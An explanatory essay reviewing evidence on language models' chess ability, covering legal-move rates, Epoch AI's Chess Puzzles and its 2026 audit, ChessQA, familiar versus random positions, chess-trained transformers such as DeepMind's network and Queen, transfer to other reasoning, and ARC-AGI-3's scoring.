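Claude's text on ChessBench argues that language models play badly because they lack an adequate internal model of the board. Its main evidence is that giving "Claude Opus" a list of legal moves raised the share of its moves that were legal from 8% to 73%.

That figure has no clear origin. The text omits which version of Claude Opus made the moves and how many games or positions were tested. It cites three pages of ChessBench data, on coherence, Elo and accuracy, but none on the effect of a list. In *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model*, jonathan (2026), the blogger who posted the text, explains that he told Claude Sonnet 5 he thought such models fall short of a competent human at chess. Claude disagreed at first, and wrote the text after he had argued with it. The figure may be correct, but readers would need the data to confirm it.

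The figure also looks wrong as a rate per move. On the Lichess-scale leaderboard, which gives models no list of legal moves, versions of Claude Opus made a legal move on the first attempt 85% to 99% of the time. The 8% and 73% may instead be the shares of games without an illegal move. In 40-move games, those shares would correspond to about 94% and 99% of moves being legal, which is close to the leaderboard's results. This is only a guess, and nobody should use the figure as a measurement until ChessBench's own data confirm it.

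Even if the figure were right, it wouldn't show that the model had no internal board. To produce a legal move, the model has to read the position, recall how the piece moves, check that its own king is safe and write the move in the required notation. A list of legal moves supplies the results of all these steps, so the improvement can't show which step had failed. The text includes the caveat that the result doesn't directly confirm a missing board.

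When Marosi and Antal's small chess model ignored a check, that was the only rule it broke. Its moves followed the rules for each piece and would have been legal if the king had not been under attack. When the researchers began training the model on replies to check, the probability it gave to such moves fell from 48% to 14% within eight training steps. The model probably could not have learned to represent the board in so few steps. More likely, it already represented the position and only had to learn that check restricts the choice of moves.

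That model learned from chess games alone, so we can't infer from the result what causes the illegal moves of a general model such as Claude. ChessArena's test of basic understanding is more relevant. Liu and colleagues gave models a position and the name of a square, and asked which piece stood there and what legal moves it had. Some of the 200 questions were traps, in which the square was empty or held a piece whose side was not to move. Three reasoning models, o3, DeepSeek-R1 and ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking, answered almost perfectly, but none of them could beat Maia-1100. Misreading the board can't have been the main cause of their weak play, which probably came from poor choices among moves they knew to be legal.

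ChessBench's own results also count against the idea that illegal moves are the main cause of weak play. If they were, the models' rankings by rating and by coherence should agree more closely. Coherence is the share of legal moves multiplied by the share of games without an illegal move. GPT-5.4 has the highest coherence, 0.915, but a rating of only 1029. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the highest rating, 1149, with a coherence of 0.810. Gemini 3.6 Flash is third by rating but not in the top five for coherence.

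In Game Arena, invalid moves became more common late in the game, even though the harness gives the model the current position at every turn, so it doesn't have to track the pieces from memory. Late positions are harder because they are less like the openings that fill the training data, and because a losing player is more often in check, where few moves are legal. The growing list of past moves might also make the model worse at using the current position.

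Two kinds of experiment could test for an internal board more directly. One gives the model only the moves and asks it to write out the resulting position. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) describes an existing benchmark that does this by having pretrained language models turn a game record into FEN. If a model gets the position right but still plays illegal moves, its problem is with the rules. The other experiment uses probes, small programs trained to read the contents of each square from the numbers inside the model while it processes a game. Researchers have used probes on models trained on chess games, but outsiders can't examine those numbers in most leading general models.

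The strongest models now rarely make illegal moves. GPT-6 Astra's first attempts are legal 99.5% of the time at high effort, and Gemini 4 Carbon's are legal 99.8% of the time at medium effort. A careful human player is still more reliable, but the text's claim that competent people never make illegal moves is an exaggeration. FIDE penalizes illegal moves because players at its tournaments sometimes make them.

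### The old model that outplayed its successors

For about two years, the best chess player among language models was gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which most users had never heard of. OpenAI released it in September 2023. It was a completion model, so it continued whatever text the user gave it, although OpenAI had also trained it to follow instructions. Within days of its release, Carlini (2023) reported in *Playing chess with large language models* that it could play chess. He wrote that, until then, developers had needed to design a machine-learning model specifically for games to make it good at chess.

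In November 2024, the blogger Dynomight compared gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct with newer models and found that nearly all of the newer ones were terrible at chess. Later measurements show the same pattern. On *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct is rated 1643 after 118 games, slightly above Maia-1100. GPT-4o, which was far better at most other tasks, is rated −53 (the scale allows negative ratings). The older model's first attempts at a move are legal 99.6% of the time, compared with 83.5% for GPT-4o.

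One explanation is the form of the request. A user could give the completion model the start of a game record, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3", and let it continue. The model had seen many such records in training, and the most likely continuation of a game between strong players is a good move. A chat model receives the same record inside a conversation, with instructions around it, and has to answer as an assistant, so the text looks much less like a page of recorded games.

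Dynomight tested this idea a week later. Adding a few examples to the prompt improved GPT-4o's play, and so did asking it to write out the whole game so far before giving its next move. Repeating the game puts the earlier moves directly before the new one, much as in the training text. Together these changes closed much of the gap with the older model, though GPT-4o still didn't quite reach its level. Chat training had therefore made the skill harder to elicit without erasing it.

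The form of the request doesn't explain why open-weight completion models also played badly. Dynomight suggested that OpenAI had used more or better chess games in training. This has some support, because OpenAI's researchers disclosed in 2023 that GPT-4's training data included games between players rated at least 1800. But OpenAI has not published the training data of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, so the explanation is plausible but unproven. Another suggestion was that instruction training damages chess skill, though the success of better prompts makes this less likely. A third was that some transformer designs are better suited to the game.

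Liu and colleagues are more skeptical, and argue that the old model relied on memorized patterns instead of reasoning. That may be true, but it can't have been reproducing whole games from memory, because most games soon reach a position that nobody has recorded, and the model kept playing well and legally after that point. A good test would be to give it random legal positions unlike those in real games. If its moves became illegal or much weaker, it would have learned what usually happens in recorded games more than how to work out a move.

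Among models that don't reason before answering, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct still had the highest rating on the Lichess-scale leaderboard in November 2026. Every language model above it came out in November 2025 or later. Prompt format may matter less for the newest models. The AI Chess Leaderboard separately ranks models that continue a game record ("continuation") and models that reason about their move ("reasoning"). Doroshenko lists top ratings of 1810 and 1869, respectively. If the two rankings share a scale, the best continuation model is now almost as strong as the best reasoning model.

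## Choosing the best move in a single chess position

The result of a full game depends on how well the model chooses moves, but also on the opponent, the rules for illegal moves and the model's earlier mistakes. Researchers can remove most of these other influences by showing the model one position and asking for the best move. The model doesn't have to remember how the game reached that point, and a mistake doesn't carry over to the next question. Every model gets the same positions, so its score doesn't depend on a pool of opponents.

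These tests usually give the position in FEN. Here is a short example:

6k1/5ppp/8/8/8/8/5PPP/3R2K1 w - - 0 1

The part before the first space describes the eight rows of the board from Black's side to White's, each read from left to right and separated by slashes. Lowercase letters are Black's pieces, capitals are White's, and digits count empty squares. "6k1" means six empty squares, the black king and one more empty square, which puts the king on g8. Black also has pawns on f7, g7 and h7. White has a rook on d1, a king on g1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2.

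The "w" means that White is to move. The first dash means that neither side can castle, and the second means that no pawn can capture en passant (a special capture available for one move only). The next number counts the half-moves since the last capture or pawn move, and the final number counts the moves in the game. A FEN string includes castling rights, which a picture of the board leaves out. It omits earlier positions, but these matter only for claiming a draw by repetition.

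White's best move is rook to d8, which is checkmate. The rook attacks the whole back row, and Black's own pawns block the king's other squares. If the second row were "5pp1" instead of "5ppp", there would be no pawn on h7 and the king could escape there. A model given a single position doesn't have to remember the game, but it still has to read the board, and if it misreads one character, it may give the wrong answer even when its analysis is sound.

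### Epoch AI's Chess Puzzles

Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) is a benchmark of 100 such positions. Epoch generated them with a program, so they don't appear in any puzzle collection that a model might have seen in training. In each game, both sides play their first six moves at random, which takes the game out of the openings that players memorize. Stockfish then takes over at a randomly chosen strength.

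After the game, Stockfish at full strength looks for positions with a single best move that the weaker version missed. The program discards positions where that move captures an undefended piece, or takes a more valuable piece with a less valuable one, because such moves are usually obvious. This leaves about one position for every five games. In Epoch's judgment, the puzzles range from fairly straightforward to fairly difficult.

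The model receives the FEN string and may write up to a million tokens before it submits a move, such as "b1c3" for a piece going from b1 to c3. It gets credit only for the best move. A typical middlegame position has about 30 legal moves, so random guessing would score about 3%.

When Epoch published the benchmark on 10 December 2025, no frontier model reached 40%. By 11 July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol led 55 models with 64.0%, according to Doroshenko. That score comes from the first version of the benchmark, which Epoch replaced in October. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, so 64% may no longer be the highest score.

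### How much a score on 100 puzzles can show

A model's score would change somewhat if Epoch's program generated another 100 puzzles of the same difficulty. The standard error measures the typical size of such changes. If a model solves a share p of n puzzles, then

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error of a 50% score on 100 puzzles is √(0.5 × 0.5/100), or 5 percentage points. The true rate, the share of such puzzles the model would solve if given an unlimited number, lies within two standard errors of the score about 95% of the time. A score of 50% is therefore compatible with a true rate from 40% to 60%.

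The difference between two scores is more uncertain than either score alone, because both contain error. Its standard error is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. For two models that each score about 50% on 100 puzzles, that is 7 points, so a lead of less than about 14 points could be chance. (This slightly overstates the uncertainty if the models solve the same puzzles, since both score higher when the set happens to be easy.) The rise from under 40% to 64% is more than three standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

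### Models and human players

Epoch AI also tested five chess players on random samples of 20 puzzles, without engines or AI. Four reported US Chess Federation ratings and one reported a chess.com rating.

| Player | Rating | Correct | Score | Average time per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2400 | 15 of 20 | 75% | 2.0 minutes |
| B | 2035 | 15 of 20 | 75% | – |
| C | 2265 | 10 of 20 | 50% | 3.2 minutes |
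| D | 1700 | 9 of 19 | 47% | 6.5 minutes |
| E | 2000 (chess.com) | 8 of 20 | 40% | 6.8 minutes |

Player D has only 19 puzzles because Epoch dropped one after the player accidentally saw an engine's solution.

With so few puzzles, the human scores are much less certain than the models' scores. A score of 75% on 20 puzzles has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Player C is rated 230 points higher than player B but scored 25 percentage points lower, which could easily be luck with only 20 puzzles.

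In December 2025, the two best players were clearly ahead of every model, by at least 35 points, or more than three standard errors. By July 2026, their lead over GPT-5.6 Sol had shrunk to 11 points, about one standard error. The true gap may be somewhat larger, because the players received harder puzzles, on which AI models scored an average of 5.4 points lower than on the full set. If Sol followed that pattern, it would have scored about 59% on the players' puzzles, 16 points below the top two, which is still only about one and a half standard errors.

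Comparing a model with the best two of five people also favors the people, because the highest of several uncertain scores are likely to include some luck. Together, the five players solved 57 of 99 puzzles, or 58%, almost exactly Sol's adjusted score. This average isn't a general measure of human ability, because it depends on who took part, and none of the players was rated as highly as a leading grandmaster. The results suggest that by July the best model had reached the range of strong club players and masters on these puzzles, but they can't show whether it was better or worse than a particular player.

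The players took a few minutes per puzzle on average and might have done better with more time. A larger human test would not take long. A player would have to attempt 75 puzzles to bring the standard error of a 75% score down to 5 points, which would take two and a half hours at player A's pace.

### The October 2026 audit

A standard error covers only the luck of which puzzles are in the set, not faults in how the test is run. Generality Labs, which audits benchmarks, looked for such faults in October 2026. It gave the benchmark its "Verified" verdict, but found that several Claude configurations had often used up their tokens without submitting an answer, and that these puzzles counted as wrong.

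Suppose a model runs out of tokens on 20 of the 100 puzzles and solves 60% of the others. Its score is 48%, the share of puzzles it solved within the limit. Of the 52 puzzles it failed, it chose a bad move on 32 and no move on the other 20, where a different limit might have changed the result. Some reasoning models also ran out of tokens on the long-input tasks of LEAPS.

The auditors also found that Epoch had given the same version label to some scores obtained with different token budgets. A second language model extracted each answer from the tested model's reply, but its errors were too rare to matter.

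Epoch released version 2 on 14 October and re-ran every model it could. The new harness shows the model how many tokens it has left. Most current models can write at most 128,000 tokens in one response, and the harness now prompts a model that reaches this limit to continue. A model that uses all one million tokens must answer immediately at its lowest reasoning effort. A simple program now compares the submitted move with the answer key.

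Forced answers are better than blanks, but they don't show what the model would have played with more time. Epoch AI records which answers were forced, so readers can check how much they affect a given score. It describes the version 2 scores as broadly similar to the old ones but not exactly comparable, so the faults don't seem to have changed the overall results much, though they may have affected the scores of the Claude models that often ran out of tokens. Epoch also can't establish which version of Stockfish it used to create the puzzles.

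The puzzle generator is public, so a company could produce thousands of similar puzzles and train a model on them. Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026) is meant to make this harder. It has the same design, with 100 positions and one best move in each, but uses a secret variant of a well-known game. If a new model improved greatly at chess and hardly at all on the secret game, training aimed at chess would be a likely reason. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from inspecting the positions or the models' replies for the kind of fault the auditors found in the chess test.

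### ChessQA and the steps before a good move

A wrong answer to a puzzle doesn't show whether the model misread the board, forgot a rule or miscalculated. *ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) tries to test the abilities behind these errors separately, with 3,500 questions in five categories that roughly follow the order in which people learn chess.

| Category | Questions | What the model must do |
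|---|---|---|
| Structural | 1,100 | Read the board, list legal moves, update the position after up to 15 moves |
| Motifs | 600 | Spot recurring patterns, such as pins and forks |
| Short Tactics | 900 | Find the first move of a short puzzle solution |
| Position Judgment | 500 | Choose the engine's evaluation from five options |
| Semantic | 400 | Choose the one true and informative comment on a move from four |

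A pinned piece, like the bishop on e2 in the earlier example of an illegal move, can't safely move because it shields a more valuable one. In a fork, one piece attacks two or more others at once.

The researchers tested 15 models, some of them both with and without reasoning. GPT-5 with reasoning scored highest, at 79.3% overall, and only four of the 23 runs exceeded 50%. GPT-5 scored 97% on the Structural questions, so it could usually read a position and apply the rules. Liu and colleagues similarly found that three reasoning models answered basic questions about the board almost perfectly but still played weakly.

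Short Tactics was the hardest category for most models, with an average score of 17.4%. Its puzzles come from the public Lichess collection, so some may have been in the models' training data. Prior exposure would normally raise scores, so the low average is even stronger evidence that the models are weak at these puzzles.

GPT-5 scored 40% on Position Judgment, its weakest reported category. The options were −400, −200, 0, 200 and 400 centipawns, where a centipawn is a hundredth of a pawn and positive numbers favor White. Random guessing would score 20%. A model that answered a quarter of the questions correctly and guessed at random on the rest would score about 40%.

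That calculation probably makes its judgment look worse than it was. A model that picked the correct side as winning but chose 200 instead of 400 received no credit, the same as one that picked the wrong side. The questions also require an engine's number, which even a good player doesn't normally need to know. Wen and colleagues report no human scores, so the 40% is better evidence of differences between models than of a gap between models and people.

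Reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 14.7 percentage points in the models tested both with and without it. GPT-5 gained the most, rising from 44.0% to 79.3%, and used about 9,100 tokens per question instead of 1,200. Runs without reasoning also had a lower token limit (8,192 instead of 32,000), but this probably seldom affected GPT-5, since it averaged only 1,200 tokens in those runs.

In some of GPT-5's wrong answers, the researchers found that it had put a knight on the wrong square or invented a piece. In others, it got the rules wrong, analyzed the position correctly but didn't give the move its analysis supported, or said that no answer existed when one did. Overall accuracy improved significantly when the researchers added a list of every piece and its square to the prompts, so part of the models' difficulty was in reading the FEN string. A FEN string with a piece list is therefore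 a better prompt than a FEN string alone for measuring only the choice of moves.

### Familiar and unfamiliar positions

A model may also find a good move because it has seen the position before. In a common opening, thousands of recorded games show what strong players did next. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Trapped in the Past?*, tried to separate such recall from reasoning by testing models on 500 positions of each of three types:

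- Familiar positions had occurred at least 1,000 times in a Lichess database of more than 2.7 million games between masters.
- Nearby positions arose from ten random legal moves at the start of a game, and none of them was in the database.
- Random positions came from placing ten pieces per side on the board at random, subject to the rules on what counts as a valid position.

The researchers ran GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 between August and October 2025. They scored each move by centipawn loss, which is how much the move worsens the player's position as evaluated by the chess engine Stockfish. A move that loses fewer than 10 centipawns is about as good as the engine's own choice, and one that loses well over 100 is a blunder. They counted an illegal move as a loss of 1,000.

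Without much reasoning, GPT-5 made a legal move in only 66.2% of all positions, compared with 58.4% for GPT-4o and 25.3% for GPT-3.5. This GPT-3.5 is the chat model, not the completion model that played well from game records. Among its legal moves, GPT-5 lost an average of 26 centipawns in familiar positions, about a quarter as much as a player choosing legal moves at random. In random positions, no model did better than the random player.

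Gains between models were also uneven. By the researchers' measure, GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o by about 70% in familiar positions, 11% in nearby ones and 6% in random ones. They projected that progress outside familiar positions would almost stop within two more generations, but warned that two steps are a weak basis for a forecast.

These results come from GPT-5 at minimal reasoning effort, and the same study shows that reasoning changes them a great deal. At moderate effort, GPT-5's average loss was 12 centipawns in familiar positions, which is strong play, and 299 in random positions. The study calls the loss in random positions "a game-losing disadvantage every single move", but an average can't show that every move was this bad. The standard deviation was 428, larger than the average, so the losses must have been very uneven. For example, if 70% of moves had lost nothing and 30% had been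 illegal, the average would have been 300 and the standard deviation 458. GPT-5 probably played many reasonable moves in these positions and some disastrous or illegal ones.

Pleiss and colleagues also argue that reasoning mainly helps a model use what it has memorized, because the benefit per token was 89% smaller in random positions than in familiar ones. They measure the benefit by dividing the loss without reasoning by the loss with it. Subtracting one loss from the other instead reverses the conclusion. Their percentages imply that reasoning cut the average loss from about 51 to 12 centipawns in familiar positions, and from about 873 to 299 in random ones. GPT-5 used about 3,400 tokens on each familiar position and 17,000 on each random one, so reasoning reduced the loss by roughly 12 centipawns per 1,000 tokens in familiar positions and 34 in random ones.

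Measuring improvement in centipawns has its own bias, since a model that already loses only 51 centipawns has little room to improve. So the experiment doesn't settle whether reasoning is mostly a way to use memorized knowledge. But GPT-5 played far better in unfamiliar positions when it reasoned, which would be surprising if reasoning only helped it recall positions it had seen.

The drop from familiar to random positions is large enough to be real, but its cause is less certain. Random positions often have many pieces under attack at once, so a single oversight does more damage. The comparison with a random player only partly corrects for this. Human masters also rely on familiar patterns and would probably do worse in such positions, so a human baseline on the same 1,500 positions would help show how unusual the models' decline is.

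ChessQA and the study by Pleiss and colleagues tested only models from 2025 and earlier. Epoch's puzzles offer an indirect check on the projected slowdown, because their games also begin with random moves and soon leave the recorded openings. Scores on these puzzles rose by at least 24 points in the seven months after December 2025, which doesn't look like a plateau. But Stockfish plays the rest of each game, so Epoch's positions are more natural than those with randomly placed pieces. A stricter test would run GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra on the random positions at high reasoning effort. If they still made illegal moves much more often than in familiar positions, their ability to follow the rules would depend on positions looking like those in real games.

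## Language models trained specifically for chess

General models may choose bad moves because the transformer architecture is badly suited to chess, or because their training contained too little of the right material. Researchers can separate these causes by training a transformer on chess and seeing how well it plays.

### DeepMind's chess transformer

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes a transformer with 270 million parameters that Google DeepMind trained to judge chess moves. It has the same basic design as a language model but is far smaller than the leading ones and does not produce text.

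The researchers took 10 million games from Lichess and had Stockfish evaluate every legal move in every position for 50 milliseconds. This gave 15.3 billion labels, which would take a single processor about 24 years to compute. Each label is the player's estimated chance of winning after the move. If Stockfish puts the player's advantage at c centipawns, then

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.00368c))

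An advantage of one pawn gives a label of 59%, and three pawns give 75%. The network receives a position and a move, and learns to predict which of 128 equal intervals between 0% and 100% contains the label. During a game, a program lists the legal moves, the network scores each one, and the program plays the highest-scoring move. The network never examines the opponent's possible replies, although Stockfish did when it produced the labels.

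The network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in blitz games against people on Lichess. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions were in its training data, so it can't have memorized most of the answers.

The network's rating was only 2299 against other programs, lower than against people. Ruoss and colleagues suggest this may be because people resign lost positions while programs play on, because the two groups' ratings aren't directly comparable, or because programs exploit the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. The lower rating is fairer to compare with those of language models that have played only programs.

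The network played without search, with one small exception. Mate in three and mate in five both count as a 100% chance of winning, so the network sometimes switched between winning plans without finishing the game. To help it finish, the researchers let Stockfish choose among its five best moves when all five scored above 99% and Stockfish confirmed this. The network still had to reach the winning positions itself.

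The result shows that a transformer can judge chess positions very well. It doesn't show whether a transformer can keep track of a game, because the network is given the whole board at every turn. An earlier study, *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, found that transformers trained on enough game records can learn to track the pieces and predict legal moves. The architecture is therefore unlikely to be the main reason general models play badly.

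But DeepMind's network was trained on labels from Stockfish, a very strong chess engine. Stockfish labeled about 29 moves per position, whereas a game record shows only the move played. In an experiment, a smaller network solved 65.7% of puzzles when trained on Stockfish's best move alone and 83.3% when trained on evaluations of every move. Most of the difference came from the number of labels. A general model that has read millions of game records has still had much less training in chess than DeepMind's network.

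### Queen, a language model joined to a chess network

Bhaskar and colleagues at Princeton wanted a model that could both play chess and explain its moves. Their model, Queen, combines a small general language model with a network from the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero.

Leela's networks learn from games the engine plays against itself. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) explains that, for an earlier network in the family, a search program explored possible continuations, and the network learned to predict which moves the search would favor and who would win. The network in Queen has 240 million parameters and 15 layers, and it represents the board as 64 tokens, one per square.

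The language model, SmolLM3, has 3 billion parameters and 36 layers. The researchers inserted extra attention layers before every second layer through most of the model. These extra layers form a "bridge" of about 470 million parameters that lets each text token draw on Leela's representation of the 64 squares. Early layers of the language model receive information from early layers of Leela, and later layers from later ones. This gives the language model access to Leela's internal analysis of the position rather than just a recommended move.

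At first, SmolLM3 couldn't interpret this information. The researchers trained the bridge on questions whose answers a program could check, such as which pieces stand on a given file or what a piece could capture after a supplied sequence of up to eight moves. Accuracy on new questions reached at least 96% in all four categories. Training the model on about 8,400 explanations written by GPT-5.6 Sol then brought its rating to 1782.

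Seven more rounds of training followed. In each round, Queen proposed three moves for a position and analyzed the position after each. Another language model merged the three analyses into one explanation of the original position, and Queen trained on the result. Queen thus learned to reach conclusions immediately that had previously required looking a move ahead. Stockfish filtered out explanations with worse lines of play and supplied a good move when all three proposals were mistakes.

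Sol's explanations weren't essential. When the researchers replaced them with explanations generated from templates and Stockfish's evaluations, the model's rating started at 2115 and reached 2497 after three rounds. The original version was rated 2346 after the same number of rounds.

### What the ratings and the removal test establish

The table shows the ratings and the share of 1,000 tactical puzzles on which the model's first move was not a mistake. The general models used high reasoning effort.

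| Model | Rating | First move not a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Leela network alone | 2987 | – |
| Queen | 2697 | 91.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 | 82.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 | 81.9% |
| Queen before the seven rounds | 1782 | 73.9% |
| Same stage, without Leela | 514 (lost every game) | 9.7% |
| Same stage, without the board questions | 514 (lost every game) | 1.3% |

The figure for Leela comes from a press account, Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine Is Removed* (2026), which notes that the researchers don't say how they measured it. The other ratings come from 32 games per model, four against each of eight engines rated from 1978 to 2865. The researchers tied the scale to Lichess ratings using Leela networks of known strength.

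For 32 games against these opponents, the Elo formula gives Queen's rating a standard error of roughly 80 points, or somewhat less if many games were drawn. Chance could easily explain the drop from 2539 to 2434 in the fifth round of training, but Queen's lead of almost 500 points over Gemini 3.1 Pro is far too large for that.

Queen was rated 514 without the Leela engine, compared with 1782 for the complete model at the same stage of training. To save money, the researchers ran this test before the seven rounds. They trained a separate version that received a written list of the pieces and their squares in place of Leela, rather than removing Leela from a finished model. Novaknown concludes that taking the engine out lowers Queen's rating by 2,183 points, but it gets that figure by subtracting 514 from 2697, the complete model's rating after the seven rounds.

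The rating of 514 is a placeholder that Bhaskar and colleagues assigned to every model that lost all its games, because the Elo formula can't rate such a player. Even a player rated 1300 would lose all 32 games against these opponents about 80% of the time. The puzzle scores are better evidence, and the fall from 73.9% to 9.7% shows that Leela contributed a great deal.

However, the model did even worse when it kept Leela but skipped the board questions. Leela is an excellent chess network, but it was of little use until the language model had learned to interpret its output. Queen therefore needed both Leela and the board questions at this stage. The test did not measure how strong the version without Leela would have become after seven rounds of training with Stockfish's help.

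Queen's better play did not automatically bring better explanations of the ideas behind its moves. GPT-5.6 Sol, as judge, scored Queen's explanations 2.76 out of 5 for correct use of chess concepts, compared with 3.30 for Gemini 3.1 Pro's and 3.61 for its own. Sol may have favored its own writing, but that wouldn't explain why Gemini also scored higher than Queen.

### Chess training without a chess network

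Liu and colleagues tried to improve an ordinary language model, Qwen3-8B, at chess without attaching a chess network. They first trained it on about 12,000 chess texts, including forum discussions and exercises in reading positions. They then added about 21,000 analyses by stronger language models, keeping only those whose final move was among Stockfish's top three.

The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task repeatedly and training strengthens the behavior that earns a higher reward. The model made eight attempts at each of 56,000 positions. The reward for an attempt was

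0.1 × correct format + 0.3 × legal move + 0.6 × top-three move

where each condition counts as 1 if met and 0 otherwise. A legal but mediocre move in the right format earned 0.4, and a top-three move earned 1. Rewarding only top-three moves didn't work, probably because the model succeeded too rarely to learn from its attempts.

Chess training raised Qwen3-8B's rating from 1335 to 1776 on ChessArena's own scale when the prompt listed the legal moves. A player that chooses moves at random is rated 1524 on this scale. The model had reached 1612 before reinforcement learning. The overall gain is well outside the margin of error, although the final rating comes from only 16 games.

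Without the list, the trained model was rated 1472, about the same as the random player. A modest amount of training had still taught it a lot about the rules, raising the share of its moves that were legal from 9.8% to 87.6% in a separate test. On puzzles with the list, its score rose from 1.4% to 10.5%, still far below o3's 55.6%.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found a similar limit in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* They trained three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters by reinforcement learning on 19,200 puzzle positions, using DeepMind's chess network to grade the moves. All three leveled off at 25–30% accuracy on puzzles. Training them first on 1,000 examples of o3's reasoning didn't help.

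The researchers think the models lacked basic knowledge of chess, which reinforcement learning could not supply. When they gave the untrained models a position and up to five moves, none wrote the resulting position correctly in FEN. A single wrong character makes a FEN answer incorrect, so the 0% score may understate what the models knew. But Queen's dependence on board questions supports the idea that a model needs a sound grasp of the position before it can benefit much from practice at choosing moves.

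The limit may also come more from the training material than from reinforcement learning itself. Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) report in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* that a 7-billion-parameter model overtook leading open-source reasoning models at chess after training first on custom chess data and then with reinforcement learning. How well the model played and reasoned after the first stage helped predict its final strength.

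Training on best moves produced the strongest play, but after reinforcement learning the model's written reasoning often didn't match the move it chose, a problem that measuring only playing strength would miss. Training on sequences of several moves produced comparable play, with reasoning that matched the chosen move more consistently.

### Whether chess training improves other reasoning

Liu and colleagues also tested their chess-trained model on other subjects. The table shows some of the scores, in percent. ZebraLogic is a set of logic puzzles in which the solver uses a list of clues to work out, for example, who lives in which house.

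| Training added to Qwen3-8B | ZebraLogic | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | DROP (reading) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9 | 18.6 | 25.2 | 85.2 |
| Chess examples | 30.4 | 15.4 | 27.5 | 82.8 |
| Chess examples, then reinforcement learning on chess | 48.0 | 19.3 | 25.2 | 83.6 |
| Chess examples, then reinforcement learning on mathematics | 42.4 | 19.7 | 25.2 | 84.1 |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics only | 28.0 | 21.3 | 25.2 | 85.5 |

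The ZebraLogic score rose by 22 points, but the other scores hardly changed or fell slightly. The gain didn't depend on reinforcement learning on chess, since reinforcement learning on mathematics worked almost as well after training on the chess examples. Without those examples, reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the score by only 2 points.

The training examples were step-by-step analyses by stronger models, so they may have taught Qwen3-8B to work more carefully. After chess training, it divided the logic puzzles into more steps and checked its answers. This would be real transfer, but of a general method rather than anything specific to chess. The tests ran with Qwen3-8B's long reasoning mode switched off, so the training may partly have restored behavior the model already had.

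Researchers could test whether chess matters by training the same model on equally long analyses of another subject, written by the same stronger models. If ZebraLogic scores rose just as much, the benefit would come from the form of the examples. These experiments also provide little evidence about transfer in the opposite direction, because Liu and colleagues don't report whether the mathematics-trained versions became better at chess.

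### Two readings of the need for special training

One interpretation is that developers can make a model competent in any domain with enough data, so a weak score mostly shows that they haven't yet trained it for that skill. If so, a neglected skill should improve quickly once a company trains for it, even if the model's general ability stays the same. DeepMind's network and Queen both fit this prediction.

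The evidence that developers can train language models to be competent is limited to domains where good examples or automatic grading are plentiful. In chess, Stockfish can evaluate billions of moves almost perfectly with little compute per move, but nobody has a comparable evaluator for legal strategy or the design of a long medical study.

The need for special training can also be read as a sign of limited transfer. A model that had learned fully general reasoning should need only the rules and a little practice to play reasonable chess. If this reading is right, progress in mathematics and programming will do little for games that developers neglect, and a chess-trained model will lose much of its strength if the rules change. GPT-5's poor moves in random positions fit these predictions, while the gain on ZebraLogic counts somewhat against them.

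The ratings of GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro aren't enough to show which reading is right, because outsiders don't know how much chess the models were trained on. Both readings could also be true, since a developer might train models in one skill after another because each skill transfers poorly to the next.

A better test would measure how much training a new skill requires. Researchers could invent a game, give successive general models the same small set of examples, and compare how quickly they improve. If transfer is growing, newer models should need fewer examples to reach the same level. If they don't, developers will have to keep training models for each new skill with almost no savings from what the models already learned.

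## New games and computer tasks, where the test set-up changes the result

ARC-AGI-3 comes close to measuring how quickly a model learns a new game, but it counts the actions the model needs rather than the training examples. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released it in March 2026. By September, the best score had risen from below 1% to 62.7%. The model that scored 62.7% also scored 99.9% on the same day with different software around it.

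### How ARC-AGI-3 works

Each game appears as a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions on what the keys do or how to win. In an invented example, one key might move a blue square, touching a red cell might send the square back to the start, and the level might end when the square reaches a gap in a wall. The player has to learn the rules by trial and error. Later levels combine the rules of earlier ones.

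According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, the designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so that general knowledge would help as little as possible. They published 25 games and kept 110 private. Leading models' scores come from 55 of the private games, which are harder than the public ones and mostly follow different rules.

The foundation tried each game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two of them completed every level on their first attempt. When ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means people as a group. A single person would probably fail some of them.

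The score depends on efficiency as well as success. If people typically complete a level in h actions and the model needs a actions, then

level score = (h/a)²

A model that needs twice as many actions as people gets 25%, and one that never finishes the level gets 0. The value of h is the median among the people who completed the level, so the model competes only with successful players. A level score can't exceed 1.15, a limit that the official scoring program applies after squaring, according to *VISTA* (2026). (The formula printed in the original paper applies it before squaring, which would allow 1.32.)

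Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights run from 1 to 5. Suppose a model matches the human action count on levels 1 and 3, needs twice as many actions on level 2 and never finishes level 4, so it never reaches level 5. Its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 1)/15, or 30%. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

Very low scores are hard to interpret under this rule. A score of 0.5% could mean that a model completed the first level of one game in 13 as efficiently as people do. It could also mean that the model completed the first level of every game but needed almost four times as many actions as people do.

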